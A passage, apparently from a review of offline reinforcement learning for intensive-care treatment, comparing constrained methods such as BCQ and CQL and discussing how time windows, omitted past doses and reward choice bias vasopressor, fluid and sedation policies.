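| Blood pressure lowered, alone or with rising heart rate and lactate | Steeper rise in vasopressors when all three worsen | Nearly the same rise in both cases | Steeper rise when all three worsened |

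MedDT had scored better than HCT-RL on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742, and its FQE score was 65.3, compared with 63.4. But on MIMIC-IV, without retraining, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when low blood pressure came with a fast heart rate and high lactate than when it came alone.

The audit shows that MedDT responds to lactate in the wrong direction, but it does not show that comfort care is the reason, because Ren and Liao had no label for patients in comfort care. HCT-RL's better results can't be credited to CQL, because HCT-RL and MedDT differ in many ways. For example, HCT-RL's imitation term gives windows with a non-zero dose 21 times the weight of the others, and that weighting alone could keep doses up. The lactate and blood-pressure results come from one training run per model, and the study did not test BCQ or plain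 CQL.

Suppose 100 patients with very high lactate have the same recorded state. Doctors stop the vasopressor in 80 who have moved to comfort care, and all of them die. They continue it in the other 20, and 6 survive. Unconstrained Q-learning would continue the drug, because 30% survival is better than zero. BCQ with τ at 0.3 would exclude continuing it, because doctors continued it only 0.25 times as often as they stopped it. CQL would switch to stopping once α exceeded about 0.16. Both methods make the fault worse here, because they override outcomes that correctly favor continuing the drug.

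### Dividing time into windows

A 4-hour window can misrepresent the order of events. If a patient's blood pressure collapses in the last hour and the doctor responds with a litre of fluid, the record may show a nearly normal average pressure and a large dose. BCQ's clinician model would then learn that doctors often give large doses at that pressure, so its filter would allow them.

Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by moving any measurement taken after a treatment into the next window. They also compared 1-hour and 4-hour windows for dueling Double DQN on 7,956 sepsis patients. With 4-hour windows, the policy recommended a vasopressor 40% more often and fluids alone 34% less often. When they replaced the network that summarises each patient's history with a similar one, the longer windows mainly raised the recommended fluid doses instead.

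Sun and Tang did a more controlled comparison for BCQ. They divided the same MIMIC-III stays into windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and scaled the fluid levels so that each level meant the same hourly rate at every window length. They tested every policy on records with all four window lengths. For example, a 4-hour policy repeated its dose four times on hourly records, while a 1-hour policy tested on 4-hour records kept the dose it chose at the start of each window. The table gives WIS scores, with the effective sample size in brackets, for the version of BCQ that uses a nearest-neighbour model of the clinicians. The clinicians scored 94.1.

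| Policy trained with | 1-hour records | 2-hour records | 4-hour records | 8-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour windows | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
| 2-hour windows | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
| 4-hour windows | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8-hour windows | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that 1-hour and 2-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall, but the evidence for this is weak. On hourly records, the confidence intervals for the 2-hour policy (94.1 to 98.0) and the 8-hour policy (91.6 to 96.4) overlap. The highest score in their table has an effective sample size below the minimum they had set. On 4-hour records, the window used in training made almost no difference. When a neural network modelled the clinicians, the shorter windows had no consistent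 advantage. The cohort also excludes stays too short for an 8-hour window.

WIS scores computed from records with the same distortions may not reveal the harm. In a simulated trial reported in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), dividing the records into windows created sequences of events that had never happened, and agents learned harmful treatments from them. Off-policy evaluation on the same data rated these treatments as beneficial, and only running the policies in the simulator revealed the harm. The paper recommends keeping the natural intervals between decisions, as Frost and Harris did in their insulin dataset. BCQ and CQL do not correct this fault, since they would treat the invented sequences as normal practice.

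Even the recorded dose can be wrong. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) considers records in which the documented drug differs from the one the patient received, with an error rate that may depend on how sick the patient is. If staff often fail to chart doses in emergencies, some of the sickest treated patients appear as untreated. A constrained policy then stays close to the charted treatments, which can differ from what clinicians gave.

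### What the state and the reward leave out

Researchers can create a hidden confounder by leaving a recorded variable out of the state. Lu and colleagues tested this by omitting the total fluid and vasopressor dose that each patient had already received. Dueling Double DQN then recommended a vasopressor at every time point. Its recommended vasopressor dosing rose 1.6 to 1.8 times, and its fluid dosing 1.7 to 3.1 times, compared with the version that included these totals.

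They attribute this to the cumulative harm of too much fluid or vasopressor. Patients who have already had a lot are more likely to do badly, and doctors are less likely to give them more. If the state omits past doses, withholding treatment is associated with these bad outcomes, so further treatment looks better than it is. All three earlier deep Q-learning studies of sepsis that they reviewed omitted past doses.

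A constraint would probably reduce this error. Lu's policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give a vasopressor to patients with mild organ failure, and BCQ would block many such recommendations. But the bias in the Q-values would still favour the higher dose among the permitted ones. Past doses, unlike unrecorded bedside observations, are in the database, so including them is the better remedy.

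The choice of reward matters in a similar way. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used 47,144 stays in MIMIC-IV to train two policies that set hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. One aimed only to reduce reported pain. The other also had a penalty for death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight of the pain term. The method penalised doses that differed from the clinicians', which served the same purpose as BCQ and CQL, though it was neither of them.

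Both policies agreed closely with clinicians on average. Patients whose care resembled either policy reported less pain. But closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with higher mortality (a rank correlation of 0.119), while closer agreement with the other policy was associated with lower mortality (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy raised opioid doses and restricted propofol, and the other policy did the reverse.

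As with the VentPilot ventilator system, these correlations do not prove that following either policy would change survival. Doctors may avoid propofol in unstable patients because it lowers blood pressure, and may rely on opioids when a patient is dying. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and list this kind of confounding as a limitation. They gave their policies a summary of each patient's earlier measurements and doses but trained no version without it, so the study does not show how much the history helped.

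The study shows that the reward can still cause harm when a policy is penalized for leaving clinical practice. Ordinary practice includes both opioid-heavy and propofol-heavy care, and the reward determined which one the policy chose. Lu's team found that policies trained without a constraint were also sensitive to the reward. When they replaced a short-term reward, the change in predicted 30-day mortality, with one based on long-term survival and final organ failure, the policies gave high fluid doses more often. In one version, the policies recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. They also varied more between random starts, even though their estimated values were similar. Luo and colleagues' rankings of constrained and unconstrained methods also changed with the reward, so researchers who use a constraint must still decide what the treatment should achieve.
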